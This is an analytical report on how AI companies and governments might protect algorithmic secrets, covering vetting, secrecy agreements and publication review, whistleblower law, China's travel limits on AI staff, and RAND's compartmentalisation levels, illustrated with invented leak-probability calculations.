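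If a second check of the flagged people were as accurate as the first and made different mistakes, it would leave about nine people under suspicion, two of them spies. But a well-trained spy who fooled the first check might fool the second too, and a researcher with many relatives in China might fail both for the same innocent reason. The National Research Council saw good theoretical grounds for combining methods in this way but found no serious studies of how well it works. It noted that doctors can usually follow up an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, while security officers have no such follow-up to the polygraph.

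### Watching people who have already passed

If most spies turn after they are hired, it makes sense to keep checking employees. The Moynihan Commission argued for this in 1997, complaining that agencies spent most of their vetting money on the first investigation and cut later ones when budgets were tight. It thought standard investigations were unlikely to catch spies, whether at hiring or later. It wanted computers to scan criminal, credit, travel and business records regularly, with the employee's permission, and closer attention to people in the most sensitive jobs.

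The government's continuous vetting now works much like this, but the government does not appear to have published how many spies the system has caught or how many loyal people it has wrongly flagged. Spying careers became shorter in Herbig's data, though this may not mean that vetting improved. Of the people who began spying before 1980, 37 per cent lasted five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. But her data end in 2015, so someone who began in 2012 could not yet have lasted five years. The data also omit long-serving spies who remained hidden. Shorter careers may also reflect better FBI work, which is separate from vetting.

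In each period, surveillance or a tip led the authorities to the spy in roughly three-fifths of the cases where the method of detection is known. The case of James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, shows how these methods can catch someone a clearance check missed. In about 1997 he began writing papers for money for a contact in China, whom he also visited there. In 2001 he returned to work for the military and regained his Top Secret clearance. The FBI found the name of his go-between, Tai-Shen Kuo, in the address book of someone else it was investigating. It arrested Kuo at Fondren's house in 2008 and only then looked into Fondren.

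Duties to report foreign contacts depend on people telling the truth. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor with a Top Secret clearance, was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and had to disclose the relationship. He changed her name on the form to a man's and went on giving her classified information.

Honest employees also often fail to report suspicious approaches. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a test in which employees received three fake recruitment messages, modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries and each more blatant than the last. No more than 39 per cent reported them. A company that relies on its researchers to report such approaches may therefore hear about fewer than half, and people tempted by an offer or frightened by a threat may be even less likely to report it.

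Automated checks also make mistakes. In 2026 Military Times reported that the Pentagon planned to use software to screen academics it funds, including AI experts. A House committee had already used AI tools to help find suspicious research partnerships. Its report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that investigates clearance applicants, thinks that automation is very useful for sorting large numbers of often duplicate alerts, but that human analysts must judge context and intent. Software that scanned AI researchers' publications would have the same problem on a large scale, because so many of these researchers have written papers with colleagues in China.

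### Deterrence, blackmail and early help

Defenders of vetting can accept all this and reply that vetting also deters people. Someone who expects an investigation may never apply, or may decide not to steal. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some people and prompts others to admit violations. These effects depend on people believing that the test works, so even an inaccurate test can produce them.

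Vetting gets most of its damaging information from the admissions of the people being vetted. In a PERSEREC study cited by the Moynihan Commission, the person under investigation supplied such information in 81 per cent of the cases where investigators found any. The National Security Agency said in 1993 that more than 95 per cent of what it learned about applicants who failed to meet its standards came from voluntary admissions during the polygraph process. This shows that the process gets people to talk about drug use or past offences, but not that it gets spies to admit spying.

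Deterrence is hard to measure, because nobody can count the people who considered spying and decided against it. It should work best on people who weigh the risks before volunteering to spy, and volunteers made up 59 per cent of Herbig's latest group. But some people take a colleague's arrest as a challenge. According to Wilder, after the FBI arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames for spying, his fellow officer Harold Nicholson decided that he could do it better and spied until the FBI caught him too.

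Vetting can also remove a blackmailer's leverage. If a researcher has told her employer about an affair or a gambling debt, and kept her job, a foreign agent gains little by threatening to reveal it. Herbig's study found low numbers for coercion, which is consistent with vetting working this way, but also with blackmail never having been common. Vetting does much less against a threat to someone's family, because the threat is just as frightening when the employer knows. The company can still find out in advance which researchers have relatives at risk, and tell those researchers whom to call if anyone approaches them.

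A first check also records what is normal for someone, which security staff need to know to recognise a sudden change in that person's finances or travel. Because a personal crisis often comes before spying, a company that notices one early may be able to help. The Moynihan Commission wanted agencies to strengthen confidential counselling for this reason. It described one man, later convicted of spying, who had sought treatment for alcoholism from a military programme but did not return after a counsellor warned him that it could hurt his career.

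These benefits could disappear if vetting makes a company careless. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in the polygraph might lead agencies to relax other precautions. In an invented example, vetting halves each person's yearly chance of betraying a secret, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, and the company then feels safe enough to share the secret with 600 people instead of 200. The expected number of betrayals rises from 0.4 to 0.6 a year.

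### Theft and lawful departures together

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of betraying it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 1 − 0.998^200, or 33 per cent. If vetting halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one betrayal falls to 18 per cent.

In the same year, 30 of the 200 leave lawfully for other jobs, which vetting does not prevent. That is 15 per cent, within the range implied by the retention figures for AI companies. If each leaver has a 5 per cent chance of passing on the secret, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one does. The chance of a leak by either route is then 86 per cent without vetting and 82 per cent with it.

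For a company that wants to keep its lead over competitors, this is a poor return on an intrusive and expensive programme. For a government that cares only about hostile states, the relevant figure is the fall from 33 to 18 per cent if departing researchers go only to friendly companies that keep the secret safe. In that case, vetting prevents nearly half of the danger. The benefit to such a government is probably somewhere between these two cases, because some departing researchers may join companies with ties to a hostile state or with poor security. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that one in ten of the leaks through departures reaches a hostile state.

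| What counts as a loss | Without vetting | If vetting halves betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Any leak, by theft or departure | 86% | 82% |
| A leak to a hostile state, if only theft reaches one | 33% | 18% |
| A leak to a hostile state, if one in ten leaks through departures also does | 42% | 30% |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that vetting halves the rate of betrayal, which is a large effect to expect from a check at hiring. If one future betrayer in five already intends to steal when hired, and the check catches 80 per cent of such people, it prevents only 16 per cent of betrayals, and the yearly chance of theft falls from 33 to 29 per cent. To halve the rate, deterrence and later monitoring would have to prevent more than two in five of the betrayals by people who were loyal when they joined.

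## Duties of silence after a researcher leaves

In the example above, 30 of the 200 people who know a secret leave in a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing it on. Vetting does not change that chance, but an enforceable promise of silence might. If it halved each person's chance, the chance that at least one of them passes on the secret would fall from 79 to 53 per cent.

The American government asks for the strictest promises of silence, which last for life. Many former officials must also submit their work for government review before publishing it. AI companies rely on ordinary contracts, which are legally weaker.

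### The government's agreement

Everyone must sign Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, before receiving access to classified information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, this requirement applied to nearly five million people when the government last revised the form. Signers promise not to give classified information to anyone who lacks authority to receive it. They accept that the government owns or controls the information, and they sign over to it any future earnings from a forbidden disclosure. These duties last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. Breaking them can also be a crime.

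A signer of SF-312 who is unsure whether something is classified must ask, but the form does not require every signer to submit manuscripts for review. The wider duty to submit writing, called prepublication review, comes from other agreements and from agency rules. One such agreement, Form 4414, covers people with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly intelligence that agencies restrict to small groups. They must submit any writing, even fiction, that contains such information or that they have reason to believe derives from it.

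The CIA goes further, requiring former staff to submit for review anything that mentions intelligence activities or concerns a subject about which they saw classified information at work. If an AI company copied this rule, a former pretraining researcher would have to submit every later paper on pretraining, including papers about work she did elsewhere. The CIA's *Publications Review Board* calls the duty to protect secrets a lifelong obligation, though the duty covers each secret only while the government considers it classified.

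### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

American courts rarely let the government stop people from publishing, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit made an exception for former intelligence officers in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti had left the CIA and was planning a book about it, and the agency asked for a court order to enforce his secrecy agreement. The court ruled that the CIA could require him to submit his manuscript but could delete only classified information that was not already public. The CIA had to reply promptly, and Marchetti could challenge its decision in court. His book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces where the agency had insisted on deletions.

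In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had served in Saigon, published a book about the city's fall without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his earnings from it. The majority reasoned that he had accepted a position of trust and that skipping the review was itself harmful, because an author may not know which details are dangerous. The government therefore had to prove only that Snepp had failed to submit the book.

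In the latest challenge, Timothy Edgar, who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, and four other former officials sued in 2019, arguing that the rules had become too vague and gave reviewers too much power. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, the Fourth Circuit agreed that they could sue because fear of the rules had led them to censor themselves. But in June 2021 the court upheld the dismissal of their case, *Edgar v. Haines*. Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* says the court found that the review systems were a reasonable way to protect sensitive information and were clear enough about what authors must submit.

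Press organisations asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that *Snepp* did not settle the legality of a system that had grown so much since 1980, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. The court declined in May 2022, which left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

All these cases concern people who worked for the government and signed an agreement with it, so they don't show that the government could impose the same duty on an engineer at a private company who has never seen a classified document.

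### Volumes, delays and complaints

The plaintiffs' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019) draws on government documents obtained under freedom of information law. It describes how much the CIA's reviewers have to read.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the CIA in a year | 43 (1977) | More than 8,400 (2015) |
| Pages reviewed by the CIA in a year | About 1,000 (mid-1970s) | 150,000 (2014) |
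| Time for a review | 13 days on average (1983) | More than a year projected for a book |

Reviewing 150,000 pages a year means reviewing 600 pages a day, assuming 250 working days. The CIA's inspector general wrote in a draft report that the board was struggling to finish reviews on time and, to some extent, to do them thoroughly. The workload has grown partly because the rules cover more people. The Defense Department once required lifetime review only for staff with access to compartmented information, about 111,000 people in 1983. By 2019 the requirement covered all 2.9 million of its employees, including many who had never seen classified information.

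The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* reports that Melvin Goodman, a former CIA officer and one of the plaintiffs, waited more than 11 months for the agency to clear a book that criticised it. It also describes Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator whose manuscript about torture came back with 113 redactions, many of which covered facts already public. In another case, the Army cleared a memoir by one of its former officers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency then demanded about 250 further deletions, including the fact that "sig int" means "signals intelligence".

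The CIA exempts some authors with a good record of compliance from its normal review process. The plaintiffs' lawyers suspected favouritism and asked for the names, but in November 2021 a court let the agency withhold them, according to the ACLU of D.C.

These accounts come mostly from people who were suing the government or from their lawyers, and the courts dismissed the case before the accounts could be tested at trial. The volume figures are more reliable because they come from the CIA. They matter for AI because researchers write short papers in a fast-moving field. A year's delay matters less for a historian's book about Vietnam than for a method for training models, which may be obsolete by then.

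The complaints about public facts also show how hard the reviewer's job is. To decide whether a paper reveals a training secret, a reviewer must know which secrets the company has and what other researchers have already published. A cautious reviewer will delete too much without this knowledge, but having it makes the reviewer one of the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

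### What a private contract can do

An AI company can ask its researchers to promise to keep its secrets, and it can require current staff to clear papers before submitting them. A former employee's duties under trade secret law continue after she leaves, but they end for any secret that becomes public, even if a competitor published it. By contrast, a government official's duty of secrecy can outlast a leak, because the government may keep treating information as classified after newspapers have printed it.

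A company also cannot claim a researcher's general skill. She may keep using what she has learned about managing a large training run, diagnosing a failure or choosing experiments, even if she learned it at her employer's expense. Much of the tacit knowledge that makes her valuable to a competitor therefore falls outside her duty of silence.

California's courts have limited the use of confidentiality agreements to get around the state's ban on noncompetes. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a former employee of a quantitative trading firm challenged an agreement that defined confidential information so broadly that it covered almost anything usable in the firm's line of business. A state appeals court refused to enforce those terms because they would in effect bar him from his profession for life, which the ban does not allow. The ruling bears directly on Aschenbrenner's proposal, which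 used the quantitative trading industry as its model for keeping AI secrets. A company in San Francisco can forbid a former researcher to disclose a specific training recipe, but it cannot forbid her to use her general knowledge of how to train models.

Enforcement also differs. The government could take Snepp's earnings without showing that he had revealed a secret, but a company suing a former researcher over a trade secret must prove that she disclosed or used it, or threatened to. A former official who reveals classified information risks prison for the disclosure itself, whereas a researcher who reveals a trade secret can be convicted of a federal crime only if prosecutors prove the intent that the trade secret statute requires.

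### Ways to bring private ideas under government secrecy

The government could try to classify an algorithmic secret. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows this only for information that the government owns, controls, produced or had produced. A method that a company develops with its own money for its own products normally meets none of these conditions, however dangerous it might be in the wrong hands. Three other legal routes could cover some private ideas.

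The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in which the government has no stake. The patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor under an order can claim compensation, but breaking the order can lead to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

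The Invention Secrecy Act has been applied to computer science before. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after he and the university objected publicly. However, the office reviews only inventions submitted in patent applications, and a company that wants to keep a training recipe secret has no reason to apply, because a patent eventually makes public how the invention works.

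The Atomic Energy Act applies whether or not anyone has filed an application. It defines "restricted data" as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment someone thinks of it, whoever that person works for.

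In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources, interviews and visits to factories. A federal judge stopped publication in March. In September, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can forbid a private citizen to publish ideas he has worked out for himself.

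Congress could write a similar law for AI. The government would then have a reason to clear private researchers, as it has for people who handle restricted data, and this would solve the sponsorship problem. But a cheaper way to train a model is useful to almost everyone in the industry, whereas bomb designs have few civilian uses, so the law would need a definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary research. It also could not bind people in other countries. Morland's article shows that a secret can be hard to keep when an outsider can reconstruct it from public facts, as is common in AI.

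Government contracts are the most practical way to bind researchers to silence after they leave. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets agencies require the standard secrecy forms from contractors, licensees and grantees who have access to national security information. If an agency pays a company to develop a training method for a classified purpose, the agency can classify the result and have everyone on the project cleared. The researchers would then owe the government a lifelong duty of silence.

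Classification works best for new research that is classified from the start. If the government bought the rights to an existing recipe and classified it, the company would have to remove it from ordinary repositories and stop uncleared staff from working with it. Former employees who already knew the recipe would not have signed anything with the government. The company might also lose the ability to use its best method in commercial products, so few companies would sell their most valuable secrets this way.

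### What labs ask of people who leave

The best-known exit agreement in the AI industry protected OpenAI's reputation more than its algorithms. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

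Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had a duty to protect confidential information. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators.

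The dispute shows how much power a company can have over former staff without going to court. Someone with millions of dollars in shares may fear losing them more than being sued. A company could use the same power more narrowly by deferring part of a departing researcher's pay and cancelling it if she reveals a specified secret, though it would still have to find out that she had done so. In California, a clause that cancelled her shares if she joined a competitor would probably be unenforceable as an indirect noncompete.

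Companies also control what current staff publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. This protects a method while the company builds it into a product, but an author who changes jobs halfway through the embargo takes knowledge of the method to the new employer three months before the paper appears.

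Paid leave before joining a competitor, which Google DeepMind has given some British staff, closes this gap for a while. The secret ages during the leave, so the value of the leave depends on how soon the secret would have come out anyway. If disclosures happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance that a secret is still safe after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of disclosures a year by routes other than the person on leave.

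| Average time before others have the secret | Still secret after 6 months' leave | Still secret after 12 months' leave |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 22% | 5% |
| 1 year | 61% | 37% |
| 4 years | 88% | 78% |

Six months of paid leave protects a method nearly as well as a lifelong promise of silence if competitors usually find such methods within four months. But even a year of leave mostly delays the loss of a method that would otherwise stay secret for four years. Paid leave also keeps honest researchers from helping a competitor by accident, because they stay away from it during the leave. It does not stop a determined researcher from talking during that time.

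### When silence hides a danger

Regulators may need to know some of the secrets that researchers hold, such as a new architecture that makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories also accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

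California adopted part of this idea in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, or punish them for reporting one, though this protection has several limits.

- It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may fall outside it.
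- She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

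The last limit is relevant to OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, who had been in contact with the outside evaluator METR. SB 53 would not clearly have protected a report to METR, even one about a catastrophic danger. The law is also written for employees, so it may give less help to a researcher who has already resigned.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, including a former employee, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But building a dangerous system may be legal, and in that case the researcher has no violation to report.

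These laws reduce the conflict by sending the secret to a few officials instead of the public. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. But an official who receives a report about an unmonitorable architecture must be able to understand it, and a state attorney general's office may have to consult outside experts. A researcher worried about safety will want someone competent to read her report, but the company will want to limit whom the office can consult if it is worried about leaks.

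Bringing AI research under the classified system would strengthen the duty of silence in cases where official channels fail. Under the terms of the current SF-312, employees keep their rights to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress. But a person who takes a classified warning to the press has no such protection and may go to prison.

### What prepublication review can catch

Prepublication review was designed for people who want to publish. It can catch a secret detail that an honest author has included without realising it, which happens easily in AI research. It does much less to prevent other kinds of disclosure.

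| What a former researcher does | Is it likely to break a confidentiality agreement? | Would review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a paper that includes the recipe | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer recognises it |
| Answers questions after a talk | Yes, if she reveals the recipe | No, even if a reviewer has cleared her slides |
| Explains the recipe to a friend at dinner | Yes | No |
| Builds the recipe into a new employer's code | Yes | No |
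| Avoids an experiment that she saw fail | Unclear, since this is close to general skill | No |

The government's review rules cover speech as well as writing, but a reviewer can read only what somebody submits. The rules would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, who secretly gave his notes on the atomic bomb to a courier. Review can therefore supplement vetting but not replace it.

The intelligence agencies have also had trouble with what former staff do in new jobs. In 2021 three former members of the American intelligence community or military agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2022 Congress barred people who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts from working for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months unless they get a waiver. They also have to report some later jobs.

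This law is a better model for AI than manuscript review. A similar law could bar the few dozen people who know a particular training method from joining a company tied to a hostile state, while leaving them free to move between American labs. It would not interfere with papers or ordinary careers, and as a federal law it could override California's ban on noncompetes. But officials would have to decide which foreign companies count as tied to a hostile state, and they could do little about a researcher who had already moved to Shenzhen and did not plan to return.

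### China's limits on travel

China now requires certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials select people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. China has long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies.

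In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the rules cover. New national regulations that took effect on 15 September are public and allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", a phrase that gives officials wide discretion, according to analysts quoted by AFP in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

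A limit on a researcher's travel is easier to enforce than a promise of silence, because border officers can see her trying to leave, whereas she could break the promise without anyone noticing. The limit also makes it harder for a foreign company to hire her, but she can still talk to visitors or join a video call. Chinese developers have also published many of their best methods, which travel limits do not protect.

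China's travel restrictions may also drive people away. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers might leave China earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that Chinese scientists who return home may now be making "one way journeys". If scientists still abroad agree, fewer will go back, and the United States will keep people China had hoped to recruit.

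Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication, and checks on their publications, among the measures a company might need at the two highest security levels they define. A company can make such limits a condition of a job, but an employee can escape them by resigning. The American government has more power, though it has rarely used that power in this way. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was abroad exposing the agency's staff. Agee later travelled on passports from Grenada and Nicaragua and kept writing about the CIA.

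## Reducing the number of people who know each secret

A company can limit how many people learn a secret, which matters because it cannot erase what a former researcher remembers, and promises of silence are hard to enforce. Intelligence agencies do this with compartments, which are defined bodies of information that only listed people may see. Someone outside the group cannot steal the secret, let it slip or take it to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of RAND's framework for algorithmic secrets, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed.

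### Dr. Chen's request at each security level

RAND's framework has five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. ISL1 has no compartments, so anyone with a company login can read any team's work, including an attacker who tricks one employee into revealing a password.

RAND illustrates the levels with the researcher whose question led a colleague to paste a training recipe into a chat channel. The researcher, whom RAND calls Dr. Chen, has to help her team decide which training data to prioritise but does not need to know how the recipe works.

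ISL2 aims to stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. Only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the recipe's repository. When Dr. Chen needs information from it, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. These requests need no formal authorisation, so the arrangement depends on managers being careful. It takes little effort, and an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets the summary and her own team's work but not the recipe.

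ISL3 is designed to protect against organised criminals and insiders, and it makes the compartments formal. Each one has a written scope, a list of authorised people and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. The training team's compartment is ALPINE and Dr. Chen's is SUMMIT. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement for their own compartment, the company's login system enforces the list, and monitoring software records whatever passes between compartments. ALPINE's owner has to authorise Dr. Chen's request, and an ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

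At ISL3, the company also starts screening new staff for relevant roles and monitoring employees for unusual behaviour. Compartments make this monitoring more useful. In a company where everyone may read everything, an employee can look at six teams' recipes without breaking any rule. With compartments, she has to request access, and the requests are logged, so a security officer can ask her about them.

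At ISL4, the opponent is a leading intelligence service carrying out a standard operation. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even someone with full control of SUMMIT's servers cannot read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark that would identify it as hers if it leaked, and her computer applies the same restrictions to any document she bases on it. The company may also give different people slightly altered versions of a recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it.

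ISL4 also requires employees to get approval for foreign travel and to report relationships that could create a conflict of interest or that someone could use to pressure them. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards may search their bags when they leave a secure area.

ISL5 is for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. Researchers in a top compartment hold a clearance or have passed an equivalent check. They work only in that compartment, in a separate shielded facility, and cannot work on its secrets from home. Moving to another compartment requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. RAND also lists on-site living quarters as a possible measure.

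Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to administrators who may handle requests but not technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then hand it over on removable media at a designated place, with two people present, and wipe the media afterwards.

### What the procedure costs

From ISL2 upwards, Dr. Chen gets much the same summary at each level, but more people have to work on it as the level rises. RAND does not estimate how long each step takes. In an invented example, a company has 300 researchers, each of whom asks another team one such question a week. If each answer takes two hours of other people's time, the company spends 600 hours a week on answers, the work of 15 full-time researchers, or 5 per cent of the 300. If each answer instead takes eight hours, split between two authors, a security officer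 and the people at the handover, the share rises to 20 per cent.

Researchers would ask fewer questions, and the company would never know what it had lost as a result. A summary would give Dr. Chen only the answer to the question she thought to ask, whereas if she read the whole recipe, she might notice that one of its settings conflicts with one of her own results. Researchers in two compartments might also waste computing power on the same failed experiment because neither group can see the other's records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the rule against working in two compartments particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

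RAND's experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity, and about the value of advanced physical security, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that such security was necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought it essential for defending against states. Each group may have been describing the attacks it knew best.

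Much of the disagreement about productivity stems from disagreement about how secrets get out. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that rivals obtain half of a company's progress. If they get most of that through people, and compartments cut the share to a tenth, the company could lose up to 44 per cent of its speed before its lead grew more slowly than it does now. If rivals mostly discover the methods themselves, and compartments cut the share only to 45 per cent, a slowdown of more than 9 per cent would leave the company worse off. Nobody has measured either the slowdown or the share at a frontier company, so experts who agree on everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about compartments.

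### How compartments change the value of vetting

The earlier calculation assumed that 200 people knew a secret, that each had a 0.2 per cent chance of betraying it in a given year, and that each of the 30 who left had a 5 per cent chance of passing it on. If the company instead restricts a new secret to 20 people, three of whom leave during the year, the chance of a leak at the same rates is 1 − (0.998^20 × 0.95^3), or 18 per cent.

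| | 200 holders | 200 holders, and vetting halves betrayal | 20 holders | 20 holders, and vetting halves betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any leak | 86% | 82% | 18% | 16% |
| A leak to a hostile state, if one in ten leaks through departures reaches one | 42% | 30% | 5% | 3% |

On these figures, cutting the number of people who know each secret does far more than vetting to protect secrets from both competitors and hostile states. It reduces lawful departures by people who know a secret as well as betrayals, and nobody has to work out which employee is a spy. It also helps against elicitation and hacked accounts, which vetting hardly affects, because researchers can reveal only what they know and hackers can get only what the compromised account can open.

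With a list of 20 people instead of 200, the company could spend ten times as much on vetting each person for the same total. A check that wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal people would flag about ten of the 200 but only one of the 20, and an investigator could look into that one case properly. Aschenbrenner's proposal to vet a few dozen people intensively therefore works only if the company has already separated its secrets. If it vetted people first, it would have to check hundreds who did not need to know the secret.

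The table covers only one secret. If the company has ten secrets and a different group of 20 people knows each, 200 people could still leak something, and the chance that at least one secret gets out is still 86 per cent. But each leak now exposes one secret instead of ten. A spy who wants the whole training pipeline has to recruit somebody in every compartment that holds part of it, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see compartments as the main defence against an agent a state has planted in the company.

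Recruiters may concentrate on the 20 people who are left. But they would have to raise each person's yearly chance of betrayal about tenfold, to 2 per cent, to bring the overall chance back to the larger group's 33 per cent. A state that knows exactly whom to bribe or threaten could do that, so the list of members needs protection too. RAND advises companies to treat the meaning of the codewords as sensitive, and in its ISL5 example even colleagues do not know who belongs to ALPINE.

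A short list also fails if the spy's skills put him on it, as Klaus Fuchs's knowledge of physics might well have done.

Some people need access to several compartments for the company to function. Executives decide which methods to combine in the next model, and security staff may read the logs of everything that passes between teams. Vetting matters most for these people because compartments protect less against them than against other staff.

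Shortening an existing access list helps much less than starting with a short one. If a company reduces access to a recipe from 200 people to 20, the other 180 still remember it. They will gradually leave for other jobs, and the company has to wait for their knowledge to go out of date. Compartments therefore best protect methods that researchers have not yet discovered, and a company that wants compartments should introduce them before the next breakthrough.

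### Secrets that do not stay in a small group

Many methods are useful only if far more than 20 people know them, including engineers and infrastructure staff. If the group grows to 50 people and the rates of betrayal and departure stay the same, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 18 to 38 per cent. With 100 people, it reaches 62 per cent.

A company can still keep the group small while a method is in research and expand it when the method goes into use. Where competitors catch up within months, the research period may be a large part of the time in which secrecy has value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several ways to divide access, including separating a company's existing capabilities from its plans for future research. They also suggest tighter limits for techniques that would work on many kinds of model or stay valuable for a long time.

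Secrets as small as the few lines of code that Dario Amodei described at the Council on Foreign Relations are harder to contain. To explain how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, whoever writes Dr. Chen's summary might have to mention that the recipe works best after the team throws most of the data away. If that is the main idea, she learns the secret from the summary even though it leaves out every technique and setting.

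Encryption and access lists also cannot stop an ALPINE researcher from telling Dr. Chen the idea over lunch. At ISL5, RAND recommends forbidding staff to discuss a secret outside approved secure areas, even in private conversation. But that rule works only if employees obey it when nobody is listening. To protect an idea that fits into a sentence, the company still depends on the loyalty and discretion of everyone in the compartment, and vetting can help only with loyalty.

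### Tents and shared code at OpenAI

OpenAI has compartmentalized information, a practice it calls "information tenting". In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened access to its secrets and was vetting staff more thoroughly. Employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While OpenAI was developing the reasoning model o1, team members could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access.

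The tents slowed work and made it harder for teams to collaborate. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said that OpenAI later began giving more people access to the specific things they needed. With a single large tent, a manager has to either shut someone out or tell her far more than she needs. Dr. Chen's summary is supposed to solve this problem.

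SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI described the measures as part of a wider investment in security, not a response to any one incident. The o1 tent must predate DeepSeek's release, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Whether or not information leaked from the tent, DeepSeek's model followed about four months after that preview, so even strict separation may gain little time once a product is public.

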